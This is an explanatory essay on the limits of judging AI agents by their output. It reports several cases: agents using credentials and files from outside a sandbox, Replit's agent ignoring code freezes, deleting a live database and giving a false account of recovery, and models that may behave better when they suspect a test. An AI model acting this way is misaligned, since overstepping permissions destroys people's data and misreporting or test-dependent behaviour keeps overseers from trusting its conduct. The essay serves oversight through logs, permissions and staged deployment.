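Suppose two workers produce equally good work except on a share q of tasks. The chance that n randomly chosen tasks include at least one where they differ is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Tasks tested | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 89% | 20% | 2% |
| 1,320 | over 99% | 73% | 12% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

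The first two rows are the sizes of GDPval's graded set and its full set. If judges notice the difference only with probability s, sq replaces q in the formula. Adding tasks still helps as long as s is above zero, and the rule of three gives the number needed.

Now suppose the workers differ only in how they do the work. One asks the owner for a password, and the other uses one it has found. Both hand over the same software, so s is zero and the chance of seeing the difference is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every n.

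A significance test on the judges' verdicts would still show a difference 5% of the time by chance. An equivalence test with enough judgments would usually certify the two workers' output as alike. That result would be correct, but an employer would be wrong to treat it as a reason to give both workers the same access.

Many real cases fall in between, because conduct sometimes leaves traces. The substituted bathroom render, for example, could be found in the 3D file. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 100, and one in 50 of those cases leaves a trace in the deliverable. Then one deliverable in 5,000 contains a trace, and a tester needs about 15,000 deliverables for a 95% chance of including one that does. With records of the agent's actions, about 300 tasks would give the same chance of including a violation.

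### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block made a stronger version of this point about the Turing test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. It replies to the interrogator by finding a stored conversation that begins the same way and sending the next line. Its answers are those an intelligent person might give, but Block argued that it has no intelligence because it only looks things up. He concluded that two systems can behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in the processes that matter for intelligence.

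Nobody could build this machine. With 30 symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible strings of just 100 characters, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only a tiny share of the strings made sense, there would be far too many to store. In practice, a long and sensible conversation is therefore good evidence that a system isn't looking up its answers. We can often infer a process from its results when every other process is this implausible.

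An agent with access to passwords could plausibly ask for permission or go ahead without it. Both are easy, and either can produce working software.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. An employer doesn't need to settle this, because the two workers with the password, unlike Block's identically behaving systems, behave differently in a way that anyone watching could see. Even someone who thinks only behaviour matters should want to look at more of the workers' behaviour than the finished file shows.

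### Capable models differ in conduct

A developer can test a model's conduct by giving it a task, leaving something it shouldn't use within reach, and recording what it does. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

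Two of them have close counterparts in the Remote Labor Index results. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table pairs each Mythos result with the matching Fable model's score.

| Model | Freelance projects passed | Scenarios in which it used something from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
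| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 15.8% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 3.3% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 41.3% | 3.1% |

The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 on freelance projects could be due to chance, but Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox about 12 times as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 5.5, but their conduct was about the same. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that an employer can't infer how an agent behaves from the quality of its work.

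By the usual approximation, about 20 scenarios per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 3.1% and 39%. Detecting the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are equal for practical purposes.

Broad assessments can miss problems that a specific test finds. In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse it, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That may have been a fair average, but a customer could not have learned about the risk involving credentials from it, just as no one could have learned about the risk at construction closures from Waymo's average crash rate.

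The 39% isn't a rate for ordinary work either, because the scenarios are built to offer an opportunity. If real work offers one in every 1,000 tasks, a model that takes 39% of its opportunities will do so about once in 2,600 tasks, and one that takes 3.1% about once in 32,000. At a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a day, that is about four times a day for the first model and twice a week for the second. The firm has to estimate how often its own tasks offer an opportunity, by finding out how many passwords have been left where a model could find them.

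Monitoring real use avoids that step, but the rate it gives depends on the unit counted. In a September system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found that they were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds for one task. If each task took 200 completions and the actions were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that nearly 2% of tasks contained one.

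### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

This matters because an employer wants to know what a model does on the job, when it doesn't think it is in a test. Let w be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test. The measured rate of bad conduct is then

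w × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − w) × (rate when not)

Suppose the model is suspicious in 80% of scenarios (w = 80%) and the measured rate of misconduct is 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate on the job is also 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, all the misconduct comes from the other 20% of scenarios, where the rate must be 15.5%. The measured rate is 3.1% in both cases, so running more of the same scenarios won't show which is true.

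Tests of finished work have less of this problem. A model may try harder if it suspects a test, but it still can't write a better contract than its skill allows. Following the rules for an hour takes much less ability than writing a good contract. A good contract is therefore stronger evidence of legal skill than good conduct in a test is of good conduct at work.

Agents also sometimes mistake a live system for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that makes this mistake may do things on a live system that it would not otherwise do.

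### Reading the action logs

An action log records the commands an agent runs, the files it opens and the requests it sends. Because the finished work leaves these out, a log is the most direct remedy for the limit on output tests. It can also show near misses. In the post announcing the deletion, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The earlier breaches did much less harm, but a reviewer could have seen from them that the agent was not following the one instruction that protected the database.

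The agent's own explanation is unreliable evidence. Crane published a "confession" in which the model listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to his question, so it may not accurately describe what led to the deletion. The answer Lemkin got about recovering his data was false. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already explained how to roll an app back to an earlier version.

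The drawback of logs is their length. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it thought could involve internet access, and found three of the four security incidents. The scan had missed a group of relevant transcripts, where the company later found the fourth incident, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

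A person would need about 77 working years to read those 9.2 million at one minute each. Automated review is the only practical option at that scale, but it can miss things, as the automated judge of freelance work did. An employer can measure how much it misses by planting violations in the logs. The employer also has to keep the logs where the agent can't alter them, and to protect the customer data in them.

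Reading logs afterwards also can't stop a nine-second deletion.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Lemkin's code freeze and Crane's safety rules were both written instructions to the model. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane writes. Separate software enforces permissions, and it blocks forbidden actions whatever the model does.

Both suppliers made changes of this kind. At the time of Lemkin's incident, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases, so that changes during development don't directly modify live data. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made from its dashboard. It extended this to deletions requested by other software, such as the one PocketOS's agent made.

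Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, including harm nobody has thought to test for, but on their own they do not show how the agent behaves. If the system also logs the requests it refuses, the employer can check the agent's conduct in real working conditions by looking at attempts that did no damage.

Limiting an agent's permissions also limits what it can do, and some jobs require dangerous permissions. A database administrator, for example, has to be able to delete things. The usual compromise is to have a person approve risky actions. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to check, that takes an hour and 40 minutes of someone's time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approver sees one a week among 999 harmless ones and may well approve it out of habit. Approvers would probably catch more dangerous requests if agents asked only about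 actions that nobody can undo.

### Starting small

In a staged deployment, the agent first works on a copy of the system, then perhaps with read-only access to live data, and then for a few customers before it serves all of them. This exposes the agent to real requests while limiting how many people it can harm. It also reveals problems specific to the employer's setup, such as a forgotten access token, that no supplier's test could include.

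PocketOS's agent was already at the first stage, working in the staging environment, but the token it found also worked on the production system. The separation between the two systems therefore applied to staff but not to the agent. Before relying on a stage, an employer should check which systems each credential stored there can access.

Testing an agent for rare, serious errors mainly takes time. An agent that does 100 tasks a day needs 30 days without a serious error to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, and 300 days to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. If the model changes, part of that count has to start again. People form impressions much faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin still seemed positive about Replit at the end of the eighth day, and he discovered the deletion on the ninth. Eight days without a lost database rule out only a daily risk above 31%, at 95% confidence.

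### Incident reports without a denominator

A single employer may never see a failure that has already happened at ten others. Public collections of incidents are meant to help employers learn of such failures. The AI Incident Database, for example, files news stories such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) under numbered incidents. These reports are the best source of ideas for new conduct tests because they include failures that no test designer had thought of. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic encouraged other AI labs to conduct reviews like its own.

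The details in these entries aren't always reliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from another public collection, has an AI-generated summary and describes the data loss as permanent, though Lemkin recovered his records. Early reports tend to come out before anyone knows how an incident ended, so someone has to correct them later.

Reports also can't show how often agents do harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, but even a count by a disinterested party would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period or how many incidents their owners did not disclose. People also delete production databases, and there is no matching figure for them.

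Reporting takes staff time and may invite lawsuits or drive customers away, so companies' voluntary reports will be incomplete. Reporting is better for driverless taxis. Companies must report crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can work out a crash rate. Suppliers of AI agents could similarly publish how many tasks their agents have done with permission to change live data, and every incident in which an agent changed something it shouldn't have.
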